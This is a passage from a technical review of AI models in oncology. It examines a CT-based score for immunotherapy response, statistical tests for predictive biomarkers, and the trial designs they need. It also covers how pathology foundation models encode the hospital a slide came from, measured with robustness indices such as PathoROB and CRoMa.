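| Tongji, Wuhan | 70 | 41% | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.67 |

The Zhongshan and Tongji results are external validation, though each group has only about 30 complete responders. It is less clear whether the Fudan result is, because Fudan also supplied the 6,643 unlabelled scans and the pairs for the slice-conversion network. The paper does not report whether these included scans from the 99 test patients. The model performed worst at Fudan, so any familiarity with the hospital's scans gave no visible advantage.

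Xu and colleagues attribute the low score at Fudan to its many patients with stage IIIB or IIIC disease (48%, against 28% and 21% at the other two test hospitals). Tumour type may also have contributed. Squamous cancers were more common among complete responders than among other patients in the training group, at Zhongshan and at Tongji, but less common at Fudan. A network that had learned to associate a squamous appearance with response would therefore do well at Zhongshan and Tongji and badly at Fudan. Three hospitals are too few to establish this, but testing the network separately within squamous cancers would be a simple check.

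The study was retrospective. The 241 test patients had enrolled in a prospective observational study, but nobody ran the score on new patients as they arrived.

#### Accuracy figures that do not fit together

The paper proposes using the score to find people likely to have cancer left after treatment, because its specificity was higher than its sensitivity. Across the three test groups, it reports accuracy of 72.7% to 80.0%, specificity of 82.1% to 88.2%, and a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) of 78.1% to 82.8%.

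These ranges cannot all be right for the Fudan patients. If a positive result means a predicted complete response, a specificity of at most 88.2% among the 66 non-responders implies at least 8 false positives. A positive predictive value of at least 78.1% then requires at least 29 true positives, which makes the accuracy at least 88%. If a positive result means predicted residual cancer instead, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of at most 53%. This error need not affect the AUCs, which don't depend on a cut-off, but the proposed clinical use requires one.

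#### Clinical facts and PD-L1

Adding clinical data to the CT score did not significantly improve its predictions. Measuring how much the score adds to clinical data or tumour volume would require the AUC for each of those alone, which the paper's text does not give. The paper describes two patients with similar tumour volumes whose different outcomes matched their scores, but two selected cases cannot rule out an effect of tumour size.

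Xu and colleagues did not collect PD-L1 results, so their study cannot show that the score is better than PD-L1 or adds to it. They argue that a scan avoids the risks of a biopsy and covers the whole tumour, whereas a tissue sample may miss part of it. Covering the whole tumour is a plausible advantage, but the argument about biopsy risk is weaker because every patient in the study needed a tissue diagnosis before treatment anyway.

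Another CT system for the same treatment, LC-NICER, was 10 percentage points more accurate than PD-L1 testing, according to *Advances in Multi-Modal Biomarkers for Immunotherapy Response in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. But LC-NICER uses scans from more than one point in time, so its result is weak evidence about a score based on one scan before treatment.

It is also unclear how much the foundation model contributed, because Xu and colleagues describe no comparison in the text with the same network trained from random weights. They cite three earlier models trained from scratch that reached AUCs between 0.73 and 0.87, each on its own study's patients, which is similar to the new model's score. The outlining task probably helped, since a version of the network without it scored lower in all three test groups (0.68, 0.82 and 0.76). The full model also beat radiomics on the Fudan patients.

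To look for a biological explanation, the team applied the score to 110 other patients who had gone straight to surgery. The gene *TP53* was mutated in 51% of those with a predicted poor response and 31% of the rest. The paper calls this a strong association, but a chi-square test on the counts gives P of about 0.04, without correcting for the several genes the team compared. These patients also had no immunotherapy before surgery, so the finding cannot show why anyone responded to it.

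### Who benefits from the drug

All 702 patients received immunotherapy, so the study cannot show whether the score is predictive or only prognostic. The table gives response rates for two hypothetical markers, one predictive and one only prognostic, whose rates are identical in treated patients.

| Marker | Patients | Response with drug | Response without drug | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
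| Forecasts outcome only | Positive | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| | Negative | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Identifies who benefits | Positive | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| | Negative | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

A study of treated patients would find the same response rates, 60% and 40%, and the same AUC for both markers. If a hospital withheld the drug from marker-negative patients, those in the lower half of the table would avoid a useless treatment, but 20 in every 100 of those in the upper half would miss a response they would have had with the drug.

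#### The treatment-by-marker interaction test

Statisticians tell these cases apart by testing whether the drug's effect differs between marker groups. With D for the drug, C for the control treatment, and + and − for marker status, the interaction is

θ = [p(+,D) − p(+,C)] − [p(−,D) − p(−,C)]

where each p is the response rate in one of the four groups. For the first marker, θ = (60 − 40) − (40 − 20) = 0. For the second, it is (60 − 20) − (40 − 40) = 40 points. The test divides the estimate of θ by its standard error:

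z = θ / √[sum over the four groups of p(1 − p)/n]

Here n is the number of patients in each group. With 100 patients per group, the standard error is 9.4 points in both examples. The second marker has a z of 4.3, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The first has a z of zero, but its 95% interval runs from −18 to +18 points, so even data from 400 patients could not rule out a moderate interaction.

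A study of treated patients alone supplies only p(+,D) and p(−,D), and no statistical method can recover the other two rates from them. Random assignment also matters, because doctors who choose the treatment may give the drug to fitter patients. However, *Evidence for Treatment-by-Biomarker interaction for FDA-approved Oncology Drugs* explains that a trial randomising only marker-positive patients can support using the drug in those patients but doesn't show that the marker is a good one.

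The result also depends on the scale used to measure the drug's effect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Phase II Cancer Clinical Trials to Validate Predictive Biomarkers*, give one version of the test for differences in response rate and another for odds. In the first hypothetical example, 20 extra patients per 100 respond in both groups, but the drug multiplies the odds of response by 2.25 in marker-positive patients and by 2.67 in marker-negative patients. There is therefore a slight interaction in odds and none in response rate. The difference in rates is more useful for a treatment decision because it shows how many more patients respond.

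Zhang and colleagues apply the test to two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer, one containing pemetrexed and the other gemcitabine. The marker is the tumour's level of the enzyme thymidylate synthase. In earlier data, 48% of patients with low levels responded to the pemetrexed combination and 32% to the gemcitabine one. Among patients with high levels, 24% and 37% responded. The interaction is 29 percentage points, and the better combination differs between the groups, so the marker could guide the choice.

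A new trial would need 276 patients to have a 90% chance of confirming an interaction that large, with a 10% risk of a false positive. By the same formula, it would need about 440 patients to meet the stricter two-sided 5% standard, and about 3,700 to confirm an interaction of 10 points.

#### Complete response and survival

The missing control group matters less than usual for complete response in lung cancer, because chemotherapy alone rarely produces one. CheckMate 816, a trial of 358 patients, compared chemotherapy with and without the immunotherapy drug nivolumab before surgery. MDedge, a medical news site, reports complete response rates of 24% with nivolumab and 2.2% without it.

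Suppose a marker splits the nivolumab patients into equal halves with complete response rates of 40% and 8%. Even if every complete response to chemotherapy alone occurred in the half with the higher rate, only 4.4% of that half would have had one without nivolumab. Nivolumab would then raise the rate by about 36 points in that half and by at most 8 in the other. If the Chinese patients would also rarely have had a complete response to chemotherapy alone, a score that predicts complete response to the combination mostly predicts an effect of immunotherapy.

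Long survival does not by itself show that the drug worked, because many patients live for years without it. *Overall Survival with Neoadjuvant Nivolumab* reports that 65.4% of patients in CheckMate 816 were alive at five years with nivolumab and 55.0% without it. Within the nivolumab group, five-year survival was 95.3% after a complete response and 55.7% otherwise.

Nivolumab may have helped patients without a complete response, even though their 55.7% survival is close to the 55.0% for chemotherapy alone. That comparison excludes the best responders from the nivolumab group but not from the chemotherapy group. If the 24% who had a complete response would have had 70% survival on chemotherapy alone, the other 76% would have had about 50%, and nivolumab would have raised their survival by more than five points. Nobody knows what their survival on chemotherapy alone would have been, so a prediction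 that a patient will not have a complete response is not yet a reason to withhold the drug.

### The I3LUNG study

I3LUNG, a larger study of AI and immunotherapy in lung cancer published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026, has the same limitation. It collected data from six centres in Europe, Israel and the United States on 2,396 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, all of whom had received immunotherapy.

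The researchers combined clinical, imaging, pathology and genomic data. In its announcement, UChicago Medicine, whose oncologist Marina Garassino is the senior author, describes "two families of AI models" but does not identify either as a foundation model. A model using clinical and blood data had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.88 when scans and digital pathology were added. The announcement gives no separate figure for CT, so the improvement could have come mainly from the pathology slides. If only some patients had both scans and slides, the two AUCs may also have been measured in different groups of patients.

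The announcement says the models "consistently outperformed all standard clinical biomarkers", but it gives no figure for PD-L1. The 0.77 also suggests that any new image marker for advanced disease should have to improve on routine clinical and blood data.

In another part of the study, 20 doctors judged 100 real cases, first without the AI tool and then with it. Their AUC for identifying responders rose from 0.72 to 0.87, with the largest gains among those who weren't lung cancer specialists. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time. The doctors also agreed with one another more often when using the tool. Garassino's team takes this as a sign of more consistent reasoning, but agreement would also rise if the doctors simply adopted the tool's answers. All the patients had received the drug, so the results cannot show whether the tool would lead to better treatment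 choices.

I3LUNG is now enrolling more than 2,000 patients prospectively, according to UChicago Medicine. An earlier trial listing, *Integrative platform for personalized lung cancer care using AI*, planned 200 for this phase and classed the project as observational. A prospective phase can show whether the forecasts hold for new patients, but unless it randomly assigns treatment, it will not provide the comparison needed for an interaction test.

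### Trials that could justify withholding or choosing a drug

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) accepts high-quality retrospective data for a new AI marker that forecasts outcome, but also requires prospective clinical trials for one that predicts the effect of a treatment (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 2025, *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*). ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* adds that these trials should ideally be randomised.

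A cheaper first step would be to use finished trials. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of bladder cancer, accepts a pre-planned analysis of stored samples from a randomised trial as strong evidence if a second trial confirms it. The same approach could work for stored scans. Researchers would fix the CT model and its cut-off, score the pre-treatment scans without seeing the outcomes, and test whether the treatment's effect on survival differs between patients with high and low scores. CheckMate 816 required tumours that doctors could measure on scans, so suitable images should exist. But with its 358 patients split into four groups by treatment and score, the 95% interval for that difference in five-year survival benefit would extend about 20 percentage points either way. Researchers would have to pool several trials to detect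 anything but a very large difference.

A new trial could randomise patients within each marker group, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, or it could assign some patients to treatment guided by the score and others to usual care. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* calls the second design a biomarker-strategy trial. It is closer to real practice but can be very inefficient, because patients with favourable scores get the same treatment in both arms.

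Suppose 30% of patients have a low score, and omitting immunotherapy would reduce their five-year survival from 65% to 55%. A trial that randomised only those patients would need about 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of detecting the harm, and would have to score about 3,300 people to find them. In a strategy trial, the loss would average three percentage points across the whole arm, so the trial would need about 10,800 patients.

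It is hard to justify randomising low-score patients to go without immunotherapy while the best evidence shows that it helps patients as a whole. The FDA approved nivolumab with chemotherapy before surgery regardless of PD-L1 status, as Jungmeyer reported in *ILCN Lung Cancer News*. Analyses of stored scans would therefore first have to give good reason to doubt that low-score patients benefit. A significant interaction between score and treatment would not be enough alone. If the drug improves survival by 15 percentage points in one group and by 5 in the other, the score identifies who benefits more, but most patients in both groups would probably still want the drug.

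Whether five points is worth having depends partly on side effects. The ASCO Post's *Lung Cancer* (2026) reports on a foundation model that predicts pneumonitis, a dangerous lung inflammation, from CT scans taken before immunotherapy. An earlier CT algorithm identified 77.6% of at-risk patients, but only 25.4% of its warnings were correct, according to Grant, Patel and Azenkot (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Precision Lung Cancer Care*. If doctors had withheld immunotherapy after every warning, about three in four of the patients who went without it would not have developed pneumonitis even with treatment.

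## Pathology models that recognise the hospital

In the liver metastasis study, ranking patients only by their hospital would have given a higher AUC than two of the five foundation models achieved. The same problem occurs with tissue slides, where researchers have studied it much more closely. They have measured how strongly pathology models encode the hospital, how much this distorts predictions, and how much of it they can remove.

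### How a slide shows where it was made

Laboratories usually stain tissue slides with a purple dye and a pink one. They differ in how they preserve and cut the tissue and mix the dyes, and their scanners differ in optics, resolution, colour processing and image compression. Together, these differences give every scanned slide features characteristic of the medical centre it came from.

Pretraining does not train a network to ignore the hospital's signature. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain that self-supervised learning rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the images. A hospital's shade of pink is one such structure, because it recurs on all the hospital's slides.

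Colour is only part of the signature. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) removed all colour from tiles of prostate biopsies, and a classifier still identified the slide each tile came from with high accuracy. They attribute this to texture, compression and structural patterns.

The scanner can strongly affect a model's embeddings. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2 embeddings of lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. The embeddings did not separate tiles containing breast cancer that had spread from normal ones. Tiles from the three hospitals whose slides were scanned on the same model of scanner formed one cluster. Tiles from the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed two separate clusters.

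### How the signature becomes a shortcut

A signature does no harm by itself. It becomes a shortcut when one hospital supplies most of the cases of one class.

Suppose a team trains a cancer detector on 1,000 tiles from hospital A, 90% of which show cancer, and 1,000 from hospital B, 10% of which do. The detector can use two signals in the embedding. One reflects the tissue and gives the right answer for 80% of tiles at either hospital. The other reflects only the hospital, but it gives the right answer for 90% of the training tiles because of how the team collected them.

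If the two signs make their errors independently, the best-fitting classifier weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 for the tissue and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for the hospital, so the classifier follows the hospital sign whenever the two disagree. For example, a tile from hospital B that looks like cancer scores 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8, or a 31% probability of cancer, and the classifier calls it normal.

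| Classifier | Accuracy on new tiles in the same mix | Accuracy if half the tiles at each hospital show cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue and hospital | 90% | 50% |
| Tissue only | 80% | 80% |

A held-out test on patients from the same two hospitals would favour the worse classifier.

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that in an experiment by its researchers, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal, with high confidence, because the tile came from a hospital that had supplied mostly healthy tissue for training.

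### Ten models and their nearest neighbours

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) was an early comparison of models. It used 2,000 tiles from TCGA, a public archive of cancer slides. The tiles covered five cancers and five medical centres, with 100 tiles for each of the 20 combinations of cancer and centre used.

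They ran ten foundation models on these tiles and fitted logistic regressions to the unchanged embeddings. The regressions identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

To measure which of the two matters more in an embedding, they introduced a robustness index, called the ratio index here to distinguish it from a later version. For each tile, software finds the *k* tiles with the most similar embeddings. The index is

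R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

- i runs over all the tiles, and j over the k nearest neighbours of tile i. De Jong and colleagues set k to 50.
- y is the type of cancer and c is the medical centre.
- 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The top of the fraction counts neighbours with the same cancer, and the bottom counts neighbours from the same centre. Take one breast cancer tile from hospital A, with six neighbours:

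| Neighbour | Cancer | Hospital | Same cancer? | Same hospital? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 3 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Breast | B | Yes | No |
| 5 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 6 | Stomach | A | No | Yes |

Three neighbours share the cancer and five share the hospital, so the ratio index for this tile is 3/5, or 0.6.

Only Virchow2, with 1.2, scored above 1. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

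Even a network that scattered the tiles at random would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten models, because two tiles picked at random from this dataset have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer and the same chance of sharing a centre. The index measures the balance between information about the cancer and information about the centre, not how much useful information the embedding contains.

#### Errors drawn towards the same centre

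De Jong and colleagues also tested whether the signature causes classification errors. They classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours, and for each wrong answer they checked which centres the neighbours that had voted for it came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, the cancers for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the tile.

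For every model, the share was higher. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

Training a classifier on the embeddings does not seem to remove the problem, even though the classifier could in principle ignore the parts that encode the centre. The tiles most often misclassified because of neighbours from the same centre were also the ones that logistic regression most often got wrong, although some tiles may just be hard for any method.

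### PathoROB and its different scale

PathoROB, a larger benchmark, comes from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It has four datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and its authors used it to test 20 models. It also has a robustness index, but with a different formula:

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same biological class but come from a different centre, and OS is the number that have a different class but come from the same centre. The index ignores neighbours that share neither class nor centre. It also ignores those that share both, since their similarity could come from either.

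In the six-neighbour example, only neighbour 4 counts towards SO, while neighbours 2, 5 and 6 count towards OS, so the PathoROB index is 1/4, or 0.25. The ratio index was 0.6.

The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the class and the centre have equal influence. The ratio index has no upper limit, and the two have equal influence at 1. A PathoROB index of 0.86 is therefore a good score, while a ratio index of 0.86 means that the centre has more influence than the class. The benchmarks also use different tiles and numbers of neighbours, so one score cannot be converted into the other.

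Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB, with a correlation of 0.692 between a model's score and the amount of its training data. More data may help, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger and newer, and some do not score higher. Filiot and colleagues found that Phikon-v2, trained on 460 million tiles, scored 0.47 on PathoROB, while Phikon, trained on 40 million, scored 0.48.

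Virchow2 is among the most robust models, although 85% of its training slides came from one institution, as Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) point out in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*. This fits poorly with the obvious explanation that more data helps because it comes from more varied sources.

An average over datasets can hide a very bad result on one of them. Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on Camelyon, the Dutch lymph node tiles, which means that for every neighbour with the same diagnosis from another hospital, there were about 50 with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. UNI2-h scored 0.92 on PathoROB's oesophageal cancer tiles but 0.54 on Camelyon.

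Some of PathoROB's authors work at Aignostics, which uses the benchmark to promote its own model, Atlas 2. But the data and code are public, and outside groups have come within 0.004 of most of the published scores they tried to reproduce.

### CRoMa, a score for every image

The PathoROB index leaves out any tile that has no informative neighbour. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon tiles contributed to the score, depending on the model. Two models can therefore be scored on different tiles.

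Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), uses distances and gives every tile a score:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of another class from the same centre. If d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, CRoMa is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative score means that tiles from the same centre with a different diagnosis are closer, on average, than tiles from other centres with the same diagnosis.

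On Camelyon, the median score was positive for 13 of 20 pathology models. Virchow2 and CONCH, which was pretrained on both images and text, tied for the highest median, 0.20. But every model had some tiles for which the hospital mattered at least as much as the diagnosis. GenBio-PathFM had the lowest share of these tiles, 9%, compared with 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L.

Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on datasets in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test tiles came from hospitals in the training set, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new ones. The PathoROB index predicted losses at the training hospitals about as well, so CRoMa's main advantage is finding vulnerable images rather than ranking models.

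These robustness scores can be high partly because a model captures little about either the hospital or the disease. In a control experiment, DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, had a higher PathoROB index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all 20 at telling tumour from normal tissue.

### Whether the bias reaches whole slides

Doctors need predictions for patients rather than for individual tiles. A whole-slide predictor learns which tiles to weight most heavily, so it might also learn to ignore features that identify the hospital.

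Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this in September 2026 with six foundation models and four two-way classification tasks, each using slides from two centres. They built training sets of constant size in which the link between label and centre grew in five steps. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when label and centre are unrelated and 1 when each centre supplies only one class. With equal numbers of slides from each centre and of each class, the steps look like this:

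| Cramér's V | Share of centre A's slides in class 1 | Share of centre B's slides in class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

The middle steps are realistic. Kaunas and Umeå had the highest and lowest shares of metastases in the liver study, and equal numbers of patients from each would give a V of about 0.46.

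The test slides always had a V of 0, so a predictor that relied on the centre would lose accuracy. Carretero and colleagues summarise each model by its average balanced accuracy over the whole range of V. A model that fell in a straight line from 90% at V = 0 to 50%, which is guessing, at V = 1 would score 70. These are the results with the more robust of their two methods for combining tiles:

| Task | CONCH | KEEP | Other four models |
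| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign or malignant skin tumour | 88.4 | 82.0 | 81.9–88.6 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 79.1 | 54.8 | 56.2–65.5 |
| Ductal or lobular breast cancer | 88.8 | 85.7 | 61.7–67.2 |
| Two types of lung cancer | 83.8 | 83.4 | 63.0–69.1 |

Accuracy fell as V rose for all the models, and substantially for most combinations of model and method. CONCH and KEEP held up well on the two tasks that distinguish types of breast and lung cancer, even at high V for breast cancer, but the other four models, including Virchow2 and UNI2, did not. The bias therefore affects whole-slide predictions, including those of Virchow2, which had scored well on tiles.

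KEEP did badly on the lymph nodes. The summary score combines overall accuracy with the loss of accuracy, so KEEP may have missed many small deposits of cancer even when label and centre were not linked.

CONCH and KEEP learned from images paired with text, while the other four models learned from images alone. Text could plausibly direct a network towards biology, because descriptions of tissue mention the disease and rarely the scanner. In the skin cancer benchmark by Meseguer and colleagues, which used slides from Valencia and Granada, CONCH and KEEP again had the weakest signatures of eight models. But PLIP, which learned from images and text posted on Twitter, had the strongest, so training with text is not enough to ensure a weak signature.

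Some networks are pretrained to produce one embedding for a whole slide. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Each model's embeddings predicted the centre almost perfectly, and only PRISM had a positive median CRoMa.

### Correcting the colours or the embeddings

Stain normalisation, the oldest remedy, uses software to shift the colours of every slide towards those of a reference slide before the model processes it. This cannot remove the parts of the signature unrelated to colour.

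Batch correction works on the embeddings instead. A common method, ComBat, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches each number in the embedding, then reverses the change. This is difficult when hospital and disease are linked. Suppose a number in the embedding is exactly 1 for cancer and 0 for normal tissue at both hospitals. If cancer appears in 90% of tiles at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. A simple correction that subtracts each hospital's average turns cancer at A into 0.1 and normal tissue at B into −0.1, which shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.2. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but it has to separate them from hospital differences using the same unbalanced data.

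Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte note that performance still dropped across centres even with both stain normalisation and batch correction.

Carretero and colleagues had less success with ComBat alone. It lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 configurations and raised it in 14, for an average loss of 0.6 percentage points. It often helped on the lymph nodes, where one CONCH predictor gained 7.8 points, but nearly always hurt performance on ductal and lobular breast cancer, where one KEEP predictor lost 8.5 points. A laboratory would have to test the correction on its own task before relying on it.

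### Fine-tuning on matched images

In 2026 several groups tried changing the foundation model itself. SPECTRA, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), is the best documented of these methods. Its training images come from PLISM, a public dataset made from thin slices of one block containing 46 types of human tissue. The slices were stained in 13 ways and each was scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of every location.

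SPECTRA uses the same kind of contrastive training as FMCIB, but the two copies of an image differ because of real stains and scanners instead of artificial alterations:

1. Software picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 tissue locations.
2. For each tile from the first combination, the network has to pick out the same location among the 900 tiles from the second.
3. All 900 candidates share one stain and scanner, so the signature cannot help the network choose. It has to rely on the tissue.

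The procedure keeps the original weights fixed and trains small add-on modules that total less than 5% of the model's size. It doesn't require diagnostic labels, and the best versions came after only 100 to 200 training steps.

Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten models and raised the models' average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They released two of the fine-tuned models, but as of September 2026 they had not described the training method, so other groups cannot reproduce it. The table gives PathoROB indices for both methods.

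| Model | Unchanged | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After SPECTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | Not tested |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | Not tested |

Most models ended up near 0.9, whatever their starting point, but Phikon remained far behind. On Camelyon it rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

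Phikon-v2 changed the most visibly. After Waiv fine-tuned it, its embeddings of lymph node images grouped by whether cancer was present instead of by hospital, even though none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

SPECTRA's gains on PathoROB are somewhat inflated, because its developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. Improvements were smaller on 38 slide classification tasks that played no part in that choice, where the average AUC of each of the seven models rose by between 0.009 and 0.038. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues also trained a small add-on module on strongly altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, 2026).

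### What a higher index does not prove

The PathoROB index describes which images lie close together in an embedding, not how many diagnoses are correct. Filiot and colleagues call it a useful proxy but say it does not directly measure whether a biomarker or survival prediction remains accurate at a new hospital. SPECTRA's developers likewise say that none of their evidence measures diagnostic accuracy.

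In their prostate benchmark, Ebbert and Della Corte trained classifiers to grade cancer on eight slides and tested them on a ninth, rotating through all nine. Virchow2 has a better ratio index than Virchow (1.20 against 0.93), but it graded fewer tiles correctly on new slides (47% against 51%). Both results are poor, since giving every tile the most common grade would average about 46%.

The benchmark's nine slides are too few to rank models. They all came from one hospital, so the benchmark measures the signatures of individual slides rather than hospitals. Each slide also came from a different patient, so some of what makes it recognisable is real biology. HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides (60%) but also made slides the most recognisable (90% identified correctly). It received larger tiles than the other models, so its advantage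 may not come from its training.

Calibration can also get worse when robustness improves. In a general test of tile classification, SPECTRA worsened calibration for four of its seven models. The SPECTRA paper cites a study by Thiringer and colleagues in which scanning the same slides on different devices changed the calibration of predictions while the AUC stayed nearly constant. If one scanner added 0.1 to every predicted probability, patients between 0.4 and 0.5 would move from negative to positive at a cut-off of 0.5, so their results would depend on which scanner the hospital used.

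An index also covers only labelled differences. CRoMa and PathoROB compare medical centres, so they could miss a bias linked to patients' ancestry or to a change of staining protocol within one hospital. A good score therefore cannot replace external validation of the finished predictor, with its cut-off fixed in advance. Models that predict mutations from slides need the same validation.

### When the hospital carries real information

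Hospitals also differ in their patients. A specialist centre treats more advanced and unusual cancers than a local hospital, and the populations they serve may differ in age, ancestry and exposure to risks. Differences between two hospitals' embeddings may therefore partly reflect biology, and a method that removes all of them could remove useful biological information.

De Jong and colleagues accept that patient groups differ between centres. The parts of an embedding that encode the hospital therefore probably overlap with the parts that encode disease, so nobody can cleanly remove the hospital information afterwards. They therefore prefer models that encode less information about the hospital.

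After SPECTRA's fine-tuning, accuracy on one set of tiles from TCGA fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning may have removed shortcuts that the original models were using, or it may have erased real information about the tumours. SPECTRA reports that its experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The PLISM training images could contribute to a real loss, because their different stains are on neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells. Matching these slices may teach the network to ignore small but genuine differences.

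Rescanning the same slide avoids this ambiguity, since any change in the embedding must come from the scanner. Filiot and colleagues used 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. They had software search for the same patch of tissue across scanners, among similar-looking patches from the surrounding tissue. With H-optimus-0, the average precision was 0.91 before fine-tuning and 0.99 afterwards. At least for scanners, fine-tuning removed purely technical variation while keeping enough detail to tell neighbouring patches apart.

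Rescanning cannot show whether other differences between hospitals come from the laboratory or the patients. Researchers evaluating a diagnostic model can avoid this question by calculating the AUC separately within each hospital, as in the liver study.

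## Predicting gene mutations from images, from benchmark to hospital trial

Researchers want to predict gene mutations from images because many cancer drugs work only against tumours with a certain mutation. Sequencing a tumour takes weeks and uses up tissue, while pathologists already make a stained slide from nearly every biopsy. Comparing patients within one hospital stops a model from relying on image features that identify the hospital, but a model that predicts mutations can still use other shortcuts. Mutations tend to occur together, and many are more common in tumours of a particular grade or subtype, which may be easier to recognise on a slide than the mutation itself.

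### How a mutation could be visible

A mutation changes a protein, which can affect how tumour cells grow, stick together or attract immune cells. For example, cells with microsatellite instability (MSI) fail to repair small copying errors in their DNA. They make many abnormal proteins, and immune cells often crowd into the tumour in response, which a pathologist can see on an ordinary slide. Other mutations may have little visible effect, or the same effect as a mutation in a different gene that drives the same growth signal.

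*A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* trained about 12,000 predictors for different markers and cancers. Mutations in cancer-driving genes had the lowest average AUC of any type of marker, at 0.636, compared with 0.742 for markers in standard clinical use. The top 1% of predictors reached at least 0.909, but with so many predictors, some of those scores are probably due to luck.

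### From thousands of tiles to one prediction

Most of a slide's tiles may contain no tumour, which matters when a network pools their embeddings into one for the whole slide.

A plain average works badly when tumour tissue is scarce. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tiles, ten of which contain tumour, and one number in the embedding is 1 for tumour with the mutation and 0 for everything else. The average is 0.01, barely different from that of a slide without the mutation. Attention-based pooling uses a weighted average instead:

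z = Σₖ aₖhₖ, where aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and sₖ = wᵀ[tanh(Vhₖ) ⊙ σ(Uhₖ)]

- hₖ is the embedding of tile k, and z is the embedding of the slide.
- sₖ is the tile's score. V, U and w hold weights that the network learns.
- tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two (⊙) lets σ act as a gate, because a value near 0 switches a number off.
- aₖ is the tile's share of the total weight. The shares add up to 1.

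If the ten tumour tiles in the example score 6 and the others score 0, the tumour tiles get 80% of the weight, and the pooled number is 0.80 instead of 0.01. Training adjusts the scoring weights and the final classifier together, so tiles that help to predict the label get higher scores without anyone having to mark the tumour.

Researchers often display the attention weights as a coloured map over the slide. The map shows which tiles counted most, but not whether they counted for or against the mutation.

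### Nineteen models tested on outside patients

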